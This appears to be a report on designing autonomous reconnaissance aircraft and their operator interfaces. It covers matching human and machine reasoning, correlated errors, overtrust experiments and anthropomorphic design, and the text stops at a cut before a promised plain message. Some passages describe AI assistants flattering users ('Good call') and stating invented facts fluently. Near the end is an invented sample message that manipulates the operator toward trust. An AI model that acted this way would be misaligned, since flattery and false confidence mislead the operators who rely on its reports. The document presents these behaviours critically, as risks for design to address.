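1. They interpret the same thing as the same sign. The operator and the detector both pick out a long tube on the back of a lorry, and both take it to mean a launcher.
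2. They interpret different but related things as the same sign. Aircraft 3's heat camera picks up a warm engine under the barn roof, while the operator notices fresh tracks leading to the door. Both indicate that a vehicle arrived recently.
3. They interpret unrelated things as different signs, and their conclusions conflict. The software takes the warm engine to mean that a launcher is hiding in the barn. The operator sees trailers of grain queuing at the farm gate and concludes that the barn is in use for the harvest. Someone has to resolve the conflict, perhaps by sending aircraft 2 to look through the door.

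The list leaves out a common case, in which the system and the operator examine the same thing and disagree about what it is. The detector might label a long shape under a tarpaulin as a launcher when the operator takes it for a hay trailer. *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems* (Humr, Canan and Demir, 2024) describes how two members of a team may both know that they are in the same situation but categorise it differently, and so act differently. The paper also argues that machines cannot form shared awareness with people at all, partly because machines cannot reason about what would have happened if things had been different.

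That argument is conceptual rather than experimental, and a designer can deal with the tarpaulin without settling it. If the detector has no category for hay trailers, it has to give the shape some other label, and the operator cannot tell whether a hay trailer was among the options. If the category were added, the disagreement would be about what the object is, and a closer look could resolve it.

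The 2019 report explicitly leaves open exactly what belongs in a frame and how detailed the frame should be. This makes its tenet hard to turn into a requirement. For example, a contractor and a critic could disagree about whether software is congruent if it uses the operator's map symbols but doesn't search as a pilot would.

### Congruence, transparency and agreement

Congruence concerns how the machine reasons, while transparency is how much of that reasoning a person can see. Neither guarantees that the human and the machine will reach the same answer. In all the cases below, the operator judges the shape under the tarpaulin by its outline.

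| What the software does | Congruent | Transparent | Agrees with an operator who says "launcher" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the outline, but displays only "hay trailer" | Yes | No | No |
| Checks the outline and displays each step, ending in "hay trailer" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Compares heat patterns, and displays the comparison and the answer "launcher" | No | Yes | Yes |
| Compares heat patterns, but displays only "launcher" | No | No | Yes |

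The last case is the easiest to misread, because an operator who sees the expected answer may assume that the software relied on the same outline. The 2019 report warns that people who cannot follow a machine's reasoning may credit it with abilities it does not have. The operator might then trust the detector to find cold vehicles, which it would miss.

### Advice that matches a controller's own

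The most direct tests of whether matching helps have involved air traffic controllers. When two aircraft are on course to pass too close, which is called a conflict, a controller can turn one or both, and several solutions are usually safe. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013), in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, tested whether 16 professional controllers would accept advice more readily if it matched their own way of solving conflicts. The researchers called this match "strategic conformance".

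*Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes a simulation in which each controller first met the same conflict four times without realising it was the same one. The researchers worked out the controller's characteristic solution and scripted it to look like a computer's advice, although no algorithm had produced it. In the main experiment, controllers received either their own solution or a colleague's contrasting one, which was also safe. The researchers also varied how complex the traffic was and whether the system needed the controller's consent before it acted.

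Controllers accepted their own solutions more often, gave them higher agreement ratings and responded to them faster, but they still disagreed with them in 25 percent of cases.

The experiment is good evidence that people accept familiar answers, but weaker evidence about reasoning, because the researchers matched only the answers. A controller could agree with the advice without knowing how it was produced, and in this case it came from a recording. Both kinds of advice were workable, so the experiment could not show whether matching helps people reject bad advice.

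Westin looked into the 25 percent in later studies. One possible reason was that controllers distrust a machine whatever its advice. In a simulation, five experienced controllers received advice that supposedly came from either a human or a computer. They slightly favoured the human in questionnaires but showed no such preference in their decisions.

The display is a better explanation. Nine trainees used two versions of a diagram showing the available headings and speeds. One version gave more information about how the two aircraft affected each other. The trainees understood this version better and used it to solve more conflicts by changing speed, either alone or together with heading. The new display therefore changed the controllers' own solutions, and advice based on the old diagram may no longer have matched them. If designers copy operators' habits from an existing control station,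 a new screen may make some of those habits obsolete.

Westin also found that individual controllers were consistent over time about broad choices, such as whether to send one aircraft in front of the other or behind it and whether to move one aircraft or both, but not about details such as the exact heading. Controllers also disagreed with each other about how to solve conflicts. Software that copied one controller's exact headings would therefore copy details that the same controller might change the next day.

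A newer test used real machine learning. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues recruited 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed data from 32. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Weeks later, they received advice in three versions: one based on their own solutions, one based on the group's, and one that an algorithm had optimised without regard to anyone's preferences. Each version came with three levels of explanation, from a bare heading to a diagram with text.

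The type of advice affected how well controllers resolved conflicts, how readily they accepted the advice and how strongly they agreed with it. Their reactions to the optimised advice depended particularly on its target separation between aircraft, and were more positive when that target was closer to the margin they preferred. This suggests that some of the benefit of matching may come from a single setting, which is much easier to adjust than a whole method of reasoning. In the four-aircraft case, the equivalent might be how much fuel an aircraft must have left when it lands.

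The project also shows how hard it is to copy an individual controller's style. The 36 solutions from each controller were too few to train a reliable personal model, so the researchers built the personal advice by hand from consistent patterns in each controller's work. A military service would face the same shortage of data, and it would have to decide whose style to copy when one operator hands an aircraft to another. Westin suggests that some workplaces, such as an airliner's flight deck, may be better off with a single shared style.

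Westin also warns that operators may accept and trust advice more when it matches their own reasoning, regardless of how reliable the system is. An operator may check a familiar plan less, even when it is based on a blurred image.

### Learned and rule-based partners in Hanabi

Controllers received advice one piece at a time. The card game Hanabi tests a closer partnership, in which each player has to work out why the other made a move. Players see their partner's cards but not their own. They take turns giving a limited hint, discarding a card or playing one. They try together to build five piles in the right order, for a maximum of 25 points. A hint usually means more than its literal content. For example, experienced players may take "this card is red" to mean "play it now".

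Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, paired 29 adults with two software agents. SmartBot follows rules written by a programmer and uses common human conventions. Other-Play learned Hanabi through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, using a method designed to help it cooperate with partners it had not trained with. Each participant played three games with each agent without knowing which was which.

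Scores with the two agents did not differ significantly, but participants clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better and thought it was the better player. Three people scored 24 with Other-Play in at least one game, and all three still gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference. One of them had scored a total of 57 points with Other-Play and 28 with SmartBot.

The 19 participants who rated themselves as experts judged Other-Play much more severely than the 10 novices did, but the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues think experts rely on recognising familiar situations, and a partner with strange habits makes this knowledge less useful. One participant complained about Other-Play, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Some participants reported a low workload because they had given up trying to cooperate, which could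 also explain a low workload score in a military trial.

The experiment compared only two agents, which differ in more ways than congruence, so it does not show that people prefer rule-based agents to learned ones. In the same laboratory's next study, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), 241 people each played with two agents from a pool of several types. They gave some of their highest ratings to learned agents from a family called Off-Belief. The basic version of Off-Belief avoids private conventions and chooses moves using only the information in the game, which makes its play easier to interpret without knowing how it was trained.

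In the larger study, participants rated SmartBot and Other-Play similarly. The paper presents this as broadly in line with the earlier result, but participants in that 2021 study had strongly preferred SmartBot. The difference may come from who took part, since the 2021 group included many experienced players and its novices also rated the two agents about equally. If so, a trial with inexperienced volunteers could miss an objection that trained operators would quickly raise.

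The team's score correlated only weakly with how people rated their partner (0.20, excluding an agent that played at random). Obviously bad moves seemed to matter more. A rise of one percentage point in how often an agent discarded a card that its information showed to be playable went with a 9-point drop on a 35-point teamwork scale. That figure is an extrapolation, since only the random agent made this mistake in more than about half a percent of its moves. Participants could also press a button to flag moves they thought were questionable. Of the presses that followed a card the agent had played, 43 percent were for cards that its information already showed to be unplayable.

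Designers could make learned agents more congruent with their operators by changing the agents' training partners. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) points out that people cannot play the millions of games an agent needs, and proposes training with a model of human decisions instead. Pairs of people on one website for the card game Hanabi averaged 17 points, while the best rule-based agents had averaged 15 with human partners, so agents had room to improve. The approach can work only as well as the model, and an agent trained with a model of volunteers in a quiet room may be poorly prepared for a tired operator on a night shift.

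### Effective tactics that look wrong

Learned agents sometimes win by playing in ways that people do not recognise. Siu and colleagues (2021) list simulated dogfights among the contests in which AI has reached superhuman performance, citing DARPA's 2020 AlphaDogfight Trials. Nearly all such demonstrations pit the agent against an opponent. A surprising manoeuvre that gives an agent an advantage over an enemy pilot may cause a collision with its own wingman, so a record of victories is weak evidence of whether a pilot could fly beside the agent.

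Siu and colleagues compare the complaints about Other-Play with reactions to OpenAI Five, a team of learned agents that played the computer game Dota 2 successfully, but in a style people did not immediately understand. Their 2025 paper adds the example of a famous move by the program AlphaGo in its Go match against Lee Sedol. Observers first took the move for a mistake and later saw it as the turning point of the game.

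The 2025 paper suggests either training such moves out of a cooperative agent or explaining them to people in advance. Removing them makes sense when a teammate has to react within a second. When there is time to explain, removing a good move just because it looks odd sacrifices performance. Suppose the planner sends aircraft 4 away from a suspected vehicle so that the low sun will be behind the aircraft when it returns. The operator might mistake the turn for an error and cancel it. A message such as "Turning away for better light, back in 90 seconds" keeps the benefit of the better light and lets the operator check that the aircraft returns.

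### When the operator and the machine make the same mistakes

A machine that reasons like its operator may also make the same mistakes. If both identify launchers by their outline, covering a launcher with a tarpaulin can fool both. A detector trained on images labelled by operators will also learn some of their mistakes.

Suppose the operator and the detector each misjudge 10 percent of objects when they answer the yes-or-no question of whether an object is a military vehicle. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.10 × 0.10 = 1 percent of cases. When the errors are correlated, the formula is:

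Both wrong = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the error rate and r is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 when one party's error gives no information about the other's and 1 when both err on exactly the same objects. With a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong in 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 5.5 percent of cases. The table shows what this means for 1,000 objects.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
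|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 855 |
| They disagree | 180 | 90 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 55 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 1.2 percent | 6.0 percent |

The correlated team looks better to the operator because the operator and the system disagree half as often. But their agreed answers are wrong five times as often, and the operator gets no warning of these errors from a disagreement. The correlation of 0.5 is an illustration. The controller experiments could not have measured the real correlation because they compared workable solutions.

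Patriot shows how a common frame can contribute to such errors. In the Tornado shootdown, the crew and the software were both looking for missiles, so the software's mistake matched what the crew expected. A system that reasoned from the flight schedule might have flagged a conflict.

Different errors help only if the operator can tell which is right when the system and operator disagree. If the operator settles 80 percent of disagreements correctly, the independent team makes 10 + 36 = 46 mistakes in 1,000, compared with 55 + 18 = 73 for the correlated team. If the operator does no better than chance, both teams make 100 mistakes, the same as either member working alone. Disagreements also take time to settle. At 90 seconds each, the independent team's 180 disagreements take four and a half hours, twice as long as the correlated team's 90. A design that deliberately uses different reasoning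 therefore needs good explanations and enough staff to read them.

Research suggests that people who work with AI often fail to get this benefit. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone. According to MIT Sloan (2024), the business school where the study originated, combinations often fell short on decisions but showed more promise on creative tasks. MIT Sloan reports elsewhere that they also tended to do well where people alone outperformed AI alone. People who are better at a task may also be better at spotting the machine's mistakes.

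The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so most used older AI, and few of their tasks resemble a military search. The analysis also did not compare congruent machines with incongruent ones. But it undermines the assumption that adding a second, different judgement is enough to improve decisions. A programme should test the operator alone and the detector alone as well as the team. If the detector does better alone than with the operator, the operator may still be necessary for legal or moral reasons, but the programme should have evidence before counting the operator's review as a gain in accuracy.

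### Whether the machine's reasoning has to be understandable

Some computer scientists doubt that a machine's reasoning needs to suit people. The 2019 report cites Peter Norvig's observation that statistical models of language succeeded without being easy to interpret, so insisting on a traceable method may worsen results. It also quotes Yann LeCun, who asked in 2016, "How important is the interpretability of your taxi driver?"

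In response, the report argues that in many applications, people need to understand and correct a decision more than they need the best possible one. A footnote gives the example of a driver whose reasoning starts to matter to a passenger when he goes to the wrong airport.

LeCun's taxi comparison supports leaving the choice of route to the machine, since passengers rarely know how a driver chooses between two streets and still arrive safely. But the passenger and driver already share a great deal. Both know what an airport is, use the same street names, and understand that arriving before the flight matters more than saving a little fuel. The passenger can also see the road and ask the driver to stop. An operator and a new aircraft have none of this in common until someone designs it, so the comparison is a poor argument for neglecting whether they understand the destination in the same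 way.

Norvig's point also applies more to some parts of a system than to others. A detector would probably be less accurate if it had to recognise vehicles by rules a person could recite, but requiring it to report its results in the operator's categories should reduce its accuracy much less.

### Choosing what has to match

Designers can therefore decide part by part, and require congruence where a mismatch would cause the operator and the machine to pursue different ends or misread each other's messages. For the four aircraft, the work could go as follows:

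1. List what passes between the operator and the software, starting from the decision table for the barn. Include shared items such as the search boundary.
2. Match the goals. If the planner's goal is to report as many suspected vehicles as possible, it will linger over villages full of tractors. The operator wants a reliable account of the whole area. Test the planner on cases where the two goals call for different routes.
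3. Match the categories on which decisions depend. The detector may use 40 types of vehicle internally, but its reports should use the operator's terms, including "cannot tell". Give experienced operators and the detector the same images, and look for categories that they apply differently.
4. Match the units and reference points. A cloud base of 600 is a very different limit in feet and in metres, since 600 feet is only about 183 metres.
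5. Match the priorities. Ask operators to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as losing sight of the barn or leaving the northern strip unsearched, and put the same choices to the planner. If operators disagree among themselves, as the controllers did, the commander should set the priority.
6. Let the methods differ unless the operator has to predict the machine's next move within seconds or take over halfway through. An operator who may have to steer aircraft 3 by hand needs a search pattern that a person can continue. The detector needs no such restriction, but it should show evidence that the operator can check, such as the image and its record in similar conditions.
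7. Measure shared errors. Have operators and the detector judge the same images separately, then count how often both are wrong. If the figure is near 5 percent when independent errors would give 1, either change the detector's evidence, for example by adding a heat camera, or stop treating agreement as confirmation.

Some parts will be hard to sort this way. A search pattern, for example, is a method, but it also reflects priorities, because searching the roads first puts them ahead of the woods. When designers are unsure how to classify something, they can ask what the operator would do after misunderstanding it. If the operator would only be puzzled, an explanation will usually be enough. If the operator would give an order that made the aircraft do something unintended, as the tactical director did in Hawley's account of the Hornet shootdown, the operator's understanding of that order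 needs to match what the software does with it.

Trials can also show where a mismatch bothers people but does no harm. Including a human partner for comparison helps. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), 94 Hanabi players teamed up with another person as well as with a rule-based and a learned agent. If operators find a colleague's search routes just as puzzling as the planner's, making the planner imitate a person will not solve the problem. Designers also need to repeat these checks after a software update, which can change the machine's methods without changing its messages.

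## Choosing the system's appearance, voice and manner

A software update can also change how a machine looks and sounds. A new voice or a friendlier writing style can change what operators expect, even if the machine works exactly as before. A face, a name, a voice and fluent language all encourage anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human qualities to a machine. This matters to designers mainly because it can cause overtrust. An operator who credits aircraft 3 with a person's understanding may rely on it for things it can't do.

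### ELIZA and the inference from speech

The classic case is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. It imitated a psychotherapist by finding a pattern in what a person typed, swapping a few words and sending the result back. One rule for sentences that begin with "I am" and another that changes "my" to "your" could turn "I am worried about my brother" into "How long have you been worried about your brother?" The program needs no information about brothers or worry to do this. According to *Turing's Red Flag* (Walsh, 2015), Weizenbaum called ELIZA a "parody" of a therapist, but his secretary asked for privacy while she talked to it.

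The same trick would work in the four-aircraft case. Suppose the operator asks aloud whether a lorry is moving, and a voice answers, "I'm keeping a close eye on that lorry for you." A few lines of code could produce this sentence even with the camera pointed at a different field.

The reply is misleading because human abilities usually occur together. A colleague who can talk fluently about the lorry can also see it, remember it from yesterday and tell a funeral procession from a military convoy, so listeners infer these abilities from the speech. But programmers can attach fluent speech to a detector that has none of them.

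*Finding AI Faces in the Moon and Armies in the Clouds* (Johnson, 2023) uses a theory by Epley and colleagues to explain when people are most likely to treat a machine as a person. People know far more about people than about machines, so human explanations come to mind first. They try harder to explain something's behaviour when they need to predict it. They are also more likely to treat a machine as a person when they lack human company. All three conditions could apply to an operator working alone on a night shift, supervising software that is hard to understand.

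People tend to attribute human qualities to a machine even when its appearance is plain. Walsh let some students play with Aibo, a robot dog, and they soon credited it with emotions and feelings.

### Human-like manner and transparency

The U.S. Air Force's 2019 report advises designers against making systems appear "too human-like (too much transparency)", because users may then overestimate them. The phrase in brackets equates a human-like manner with too much transparency, but designers can vary the two separately, as these invented messages show.

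| | Gives no reasons | Gives reasons and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Plain manner | "Launcher at barn." | "Suspected launcher at barn. Roof hides half of it. About half of such reports are right." |
| Human-like manner | "I've found you a launcher!" | "I think I've spotted a launcher, but I can only see half of it, and I'm wrong about half the time in villages." |

ELIZA belongs in the bottom left. A page before the warning, the report cites ELIZA as an example of how missing transparency can cause overestimates, so the warning makes sense only if it concerns manner. A designer who took the bracketed words literally might remove the reasons and keep the personality, the worst of the four combinations.

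The same report calls for natural communication, such as speech, tone of voice, facial expression and body language. Experienced human teams use these to convey a lot of information and nuance quickly. Much of what makes communication natural has nothing to do with personality, so this advice conflicts less with the warning than it seems to. In one of the report's examples, an operator marks an area on a map while saying "loiter here", which the aircraft can obey without having a name or a face. The report also recommends what it calls etiquette, such as not interrupting a busy operator, and says this can improve performance regardless of how reliable the system is.

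Natural input is not always faster either. The report cites an evaluation in which a seated person making frequent inputs on a monitor worked more efficiently with a mouse and keyboard than with speech or touch. The operator of the four aircraft works in much the same way. Speech has a clearer advantage for someone whose hands or eyes are busy, such as a soldier on foot.

The report cites two examples as evidence that human-like design causes overtrust: ELIZA, and a robot that got past building security by posing as a food-delivery robot. The second is a poor example because the people who met the robot knew it was a robot but were wrong about its purpose.

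### Machines that identify themselves

Walsh, a computer scientist, proposed a "Turing Red Flag" law to prevent confusion between machines and people. He named it after Alan Turing, who suggested testing whether a machine could pass for a human, and after an 1865 British law that required someone to walk in front of motor vehicles with a red flag. Under his proposal, designers should make an autonomous system unlikely to be mistaken for anything else, and the system should identify itself at the start of any interaction, including one with another machine.

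He compares the first part to a California law that requires toy guns displayed in public to be clear or brightly coloured, so that police don't mistake them for real ones. The second part covers accidental confusion. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) links the proposal to Google Duplex, a telephone assistant that booked restaurants. Its human speech tics were so convincing that the person answering thought a human was calling.

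Walsh accepts that some deception may be useful, for example in interactive fiction, and that society might repeal the law once such machines are common. He answers the objection that the law is premature by arguing that people overestimate machines long before the machines can behave like humans.

The operator of the four aircraft already knows they are machines, so the proposal would matter more in a headquarters where staff and software write in the same message channel. There, "Possible launcher at the barn" might come from an analyst who has studied the picture or from a detector that has matched a pattern, and readers need to know which. Labelling every message would be safer than a single introduction at the start of a shift, because people join late and forward messages to others.

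*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2014 paper, would require lethal autonomous systems to carry a fixed sign that people outside the team can recognise from a distance, as the Geneva Conventions require of some combatants. Johnson expects armed forces to use or suppress human-like cues for deception, so they may resist identifying their machines to an enemy, but they should still identify them clearly to their own operators.

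Identification does not prevent overtrust, however. In the most relevant experiments, everyone knew that the adviser was a robot.

### Robot advice on whether to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants commanded a simulated armed drone. At each of 12 destinations, they saw eight aerial photographs, one after another, for 0.65 seconds each. Each photograph was marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which one it had carried. They answered, rated their confidence, heard or read a robot's opinion and answered again. Then they chose whether to fire a missile or withdraw.

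The robot said in its introduction that it could process such images but could make mistakes, and it told participants that the final decision was theirs. It actually processed no images and disagreed with each participant in half the trials, whatever the right answer was. Participants never learned whether they had been correct.

To make the choices feel serious, the researchers showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. They also explained that surviving enemies would kill civilians, so refusing to fire would not protect the innocent.

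| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students in a laboratory | 423 people in the US, online |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers kept when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Answers correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Choices to fire or withdraw that went against the first answer, after disagreement | 61.9% | 66.7% |

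The last accuracy figure is below 50 percent, even though the advice was random, because the robot was contradicting answers that were more often right than wrong. If a person's first answer is right 65 percent of the time, someone who always gave in to the robot would be right in only 35 percent of the disagreements, compared with 65 percent for someone who never did. The result in the second experiment was much closer to the 35 percent expected from always giving in.

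*Study* (2024), UC Merced's summary, says that people's accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent after the robot's advice, but those figures cover only the half of the trials in which the robot disagreed with them. When it agreed, people almost always kept their answers, so their accuracy hardly changed. Over all trials, final accuracy was probably about 63 percent in the first experiment and 53 percent in the second.

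The robot's agreement did a different kind of harm by raising people's confidence without giving them any information. Those who kept their answers after the robot agreed became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale. In the four-aircraft case, an operator might check a report less carefully after such agreement.

### The small effect of a human-like robot

The first experiment compared a life-sized humanoid robot in the room with a projection of the same robot. Participants rated the physical robot as slightly more intelligent, but its presence did not significantly affect how often they gave in. Holbrook and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people were more willing to follow strange suggestions, such as throwing books in the rubbish, when a robot was physically present, but they note that studies have not consistently found an advantage for physical robots.

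The second experiment varied how human-like the robot was.

| Version | Participants | Answers reversed when it disagreed | Rated human-likeness (1–5) | Rated intelligence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animated humanoid that spoke and gestured | 146 | 67.9% | 2.61 | 4.00 |
| Box with cameras that spoke the same lines | 139 | 68.9% | 2.54 | 4.17 |
| Same box, with its verdicts in a text box | 138 | 65.1% | 2.30 | 3.97 |

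In the statistical model, both talking versions were significantly more persuasive than the text version when people identified targets. For the decision to fire, the humanoid's effect was borderline and the talking box had none. The raw differences were only 3 or 4 percentage points. With roughly 850 disagreements in each group, chance alone would often produce a gap of 2 or 3 points, so even this small effect is uncertain.

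The talking box was at least as persuasive as the humanoid, which suggests that speech and reactions mattered more than the body. However, even the text version had explained the task aloud before the trials began, so no group worked with a system that had never spoken.

People gave in to every version of the robot about two-thirds of the time, so removing its face would have prevented very little of the overtrust. Their opinion of the robot's competence explains the overtrust better. The more intelligent they thought it was, the more often they reversed their answers. They rated the robot's ability at this particular task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85.

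Participants who believed the robot was usually right had good reason to give in. That belief was wrong, but they had little chance to correct it. Their main clue was how often the robot disagreed with them. A person who is right 70 percent of the time and a robot that is right 90 percent of the time would disagree in 34 percent of trials, or about 4 out of 12. The robot actually disagreed in 6, too small a difference from 4 to notice. Showing a detector's record in similar conditions beside its report would have helped more than changing the robot's appearance.

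Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the machine's advice, or giving the advice only on request. Similar measures reduced overtrust in a study of healthy meal planning. However, Holbrook's participants had already committed to an answer, with as much time as they wanted, and most still changed it. Asking the four-aircraft operator to label the image before seeing the detector's label may therefore help only if the image provides enough evidence to defend the answer.

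The experiments do not measure how often military operators overtrust a system, because the participants were not trained crews and the task tested memory for symbols rather than skill at recognising vehicles. Holbrook and colleagues recommend that future work use more realistic tasks and people with relevant experience. They also think stress might strengthen anthropomorphism, because suppressing it seems to take mental effort, but their task was not especially stressful.

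### Warmth, flattery and doubt in language models

Language models, the software behind chatbots, can have a friendly manner without a body. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) tested which parts of that manner affect trust. In the study, 115 people talked to a chatbot based on Google's Gemini 2.0 about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. Each person had 18 exchanges and rated the chatbot after every two.

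For 58 participants, the researchers instructed the chatbot to show low, medium or high warmth and competence, in every combination. On seven-point scales, the change from the lowest to the highest level had these effects:

| | Rated human-likeness | Rated trust |
|---|---|---|
| More warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| More competence | No significant effect | +2.31 |

Raising warmth from low to medium produced nearly all of its effect on trust. This suggests that a polite, competent military assistant doesn't need a personality to earn trust. But participants could judge competence only from the replies, and a capable-sounding reply may be false. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) warns that models generate invented facts in the same fluent, confident language as true ones, and that citations and an assertive tone can make the output seem more authoritative.

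The other 57 participants encountered different levels of two kinds of empathy. Recognising what the user was going through raised trust by about half a point. Appearing to share the user's feelings made the system seem more human-like but did not raise trust. At the four-aircraft station, "Four reports waiting, oldest two minutes" would show that the system recognises the operator's situation, while "That must be so stressful" would add only the appearance of feeling.

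Most participants were students, and none of the topics resembled a military task. Johnson found so few unclassified studies of soldiers and human-like machines that he relied mainly on civilian research. Experiments with military staff are needed to test whether the same pattern holds for an assistant that drafts orders or summarises reports.

How people see a system depends on how an organisation introduces it as well as on how it talks. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that calling a language model a companion changes which mental abilities people think it has. A training course that introduces an aircraft as "your new partner" could therefore undo some of the effect of a plain interface.

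Flattery is another risk. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) links it to greater dependence on the software and less willingness to help other people. A military assistant could flatter its user by agreeing too readily. If an officer suggests that a convoy is hostile and the assistant replies "Good call", the officer becomes more confident without any new evidence. A useful assistant would reply with any evidence for or against the suggestion.

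Expressions of doubt need similar care. Holbrook's robot told people only once, at the start, that it could be wrong, and they still deferred to it. A warning attached to a particular report gives the operator something to check. Its wording matters, especially in a coalition. *Humanizing Machines* (2025) says that "maybe" sounds polite to Americans but evasive to Koreans. A concrete statement such as "Roof hides half of the vehicle" leaves less room for misunderstanding.

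### The case for human-like features

The main argument for human-like features is that they help soldiers understand a machine quickly. Cappuccio, Galliott and Sandoval (2021), in *Mapping Meaning and Purpose in Human-Robot Teams*, point out that soldiers working beside a machine may have little time for menus and explanations. They need to recognise what it is trying to do as easily as they would a comrade's purpose from his movements. In their view, designers could not suppress anthropomorphism entirely and should not want to, because it lets people understand the machine's behaviour in terms of goals.

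The paper is philosophical and reports no trial, but attributing desires to a machine does help people make simple predictions about it. An operator who thinks that aircraft 2 "wants to see behind the barn" will correctly expect it to fly around the barn, but would be misled by thinking that it also wants to avoid frightening the farmer. Designers can support the useful predictions by making the aircraft's purpose visible, for example with a line on the map from the aircraft to the place it is going to inspect.

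Human-like features can also make people more willing to accept a system. The 2019 report says that people often trust agents with more of these features, which could reduce undertrust. However, acceptance that depends on them may not last. *Humanizing Machines* describes research in which "I" and emotional language made language models seem more credible and less risky. The same language also raised expectations, so a single failure could make people angrier.

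Other research suggests that humanlike behaviour can help restore trust after an error. Holbrook and colleagues describe a robot that made an obvious mistake and reacted with a humanlike face and voice. People considered it more trustworthy than a neutral version that had made no mistake, apparently because the reaction suggested it was aware of what had happened.

An apology could help a crew return to a system that is reliable overall, but it may also restore trust while the fault remains. If aircraft 3 has mistaken a hay trailer for a launcher, the operator needs to know whether it will do so again. Unlike "Sorry about that", the message "Known error with covered trailers, not yet fixed" gives the operator this information and should make them more cautious near farms.

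### The word "teammate"

The 2019 report regularly calls autonomous systems teammates. It cites Klein and colleagues' list of ten challenges in making a machine a teammate. For example, the machine should signal its status and intentions, accept direction, help negotiate goals and manage demands on people's attention. The word "teammate" is useful in practice because engineers can turn these challenges into requirements that they might overlook if they thought of the aircraft only as a tool.

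But the word also suggests things that no requirement covers. The report quotes a definition of a team as people who depend on each other and share goals they value. The operator and aircraft 3 depend on each other, but the aircraft does not value finding launchers. The report also describes a proposal to design for "benevolence", so that the human believes the machine wants to do its teammate no harm. Software can contain a rule against flying low over friendly troops, but an operator who believes in the machine's goodwill may expect it to protect those troops in situations that no rule covers.

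In *Is there a Human in the Machine?*, Johnson (2024) fears that soldiers might come to see AI teammates as more deserving of protection than human enemies. People may also feel less responsible for a task when its interface seems human, and blame the machine if it fails. He quotes the Defense Science Board's warning that treating uncrewed systems as if they could reason about morality distracts from designing proper rules of engagement. In his 2023 article, Johnson called much of his discussion conceptual and speculative, so these are possibilities to test rather than established effects.

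The dispute over the word "teammate" is easier to settle if designers and operators use different words. Engineers can use "teammate" as a reminder of useful behaviour. Manuals and displays should describe the behaviour itself, such as "Aircraft 3 will tell you when it cannot finish its search", and state its limits. For example, if aircraft 3 loses its radio link, it might fly home along a stored route. An operator who thinks of it as a wingman may expect it to continue the search, because a human wingman would try to work out what the commander now wants.

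### A guide to individual features

Designers can choose features one at a time. The suggestions below combine evidence with judgement because experiments have not isolated most of these features in military work.

| Feature | What it can offer | What it risks | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | A quick way to tell aircraft apart | A personal name suggests one continuing individual, even after new software, and may encourage attachment | Compare "Aircraft 3" with a personal name. Ask operators what it can do, and whether they would risk losing it to protect people |
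| Voice | It reaches an operator who is looking elsewhere | A human voice suggests a person who is watching, and may sound like a colleague on the radio | Mix human and machine messages. Count how often operators confuse the two, in quiet and in noise |
| Pronouns | "I" makes sentences short | "I see" suggests understanding, and "we decided" hides who decided | Change only the pronouns. Ask who made each decision and who should answer for it |
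| Emotion words | "Worried" may attract attention | They suggest concern, and say little about urgency | Compare "I'm worried about fuel" with "Must leave in 6 minutes". Check which aircraft operators deal with first |
| Apology | It may help people return to a reliable system | It may restore trust before anyone has fixed the fault | Stage the same error with and without a repair. Reliance should recover only after the repair |
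| Stated confidence | It can show which reports need checking | An assertive tone may outweigh weak evidence | Vary the tone and the evidence separately. Acceptance should follow the evidence |

Every test should include cases in which the machine is wrong, because a friendlier version may look better simply because it makes people more likely to agree with it. The versions must also contain the same information. If only the friendly one gives reasons, nobody can tell whether the friendliness or the reasons made the difference.

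Small trials will miss small effects. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between reversal rates of 65 and 68 percent, a trial would need roughly 4,000 disagreements for each version, even if every decision were independent. Twenty operators who each face 20 disagreements provide only 400. If a trial of that size finds no difference, the plainer version is the safer choice unless the human-like one has a clear benefit, such as faster responses.

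A language model constantly writes new sentences, so nobody can approve each one in advance and its output needs continuing checks. Designers can sample its messages and score how human-like they are using HumT and AnthroScore, two measures that *Humanizing Machines* recommends. Reviewers should still read the samples, since a message that sounds mechanical can contain exaggerated claims.

Here is an invented message that uses all six features badly:

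"Hi, it's Max! I'm so glad we agree about the barn. I've had a really good look, and I'm confident it's a launcher. Sorry about the hay trailer earlier. I felt terrible, but trust me on this one!"

A plain version might read:

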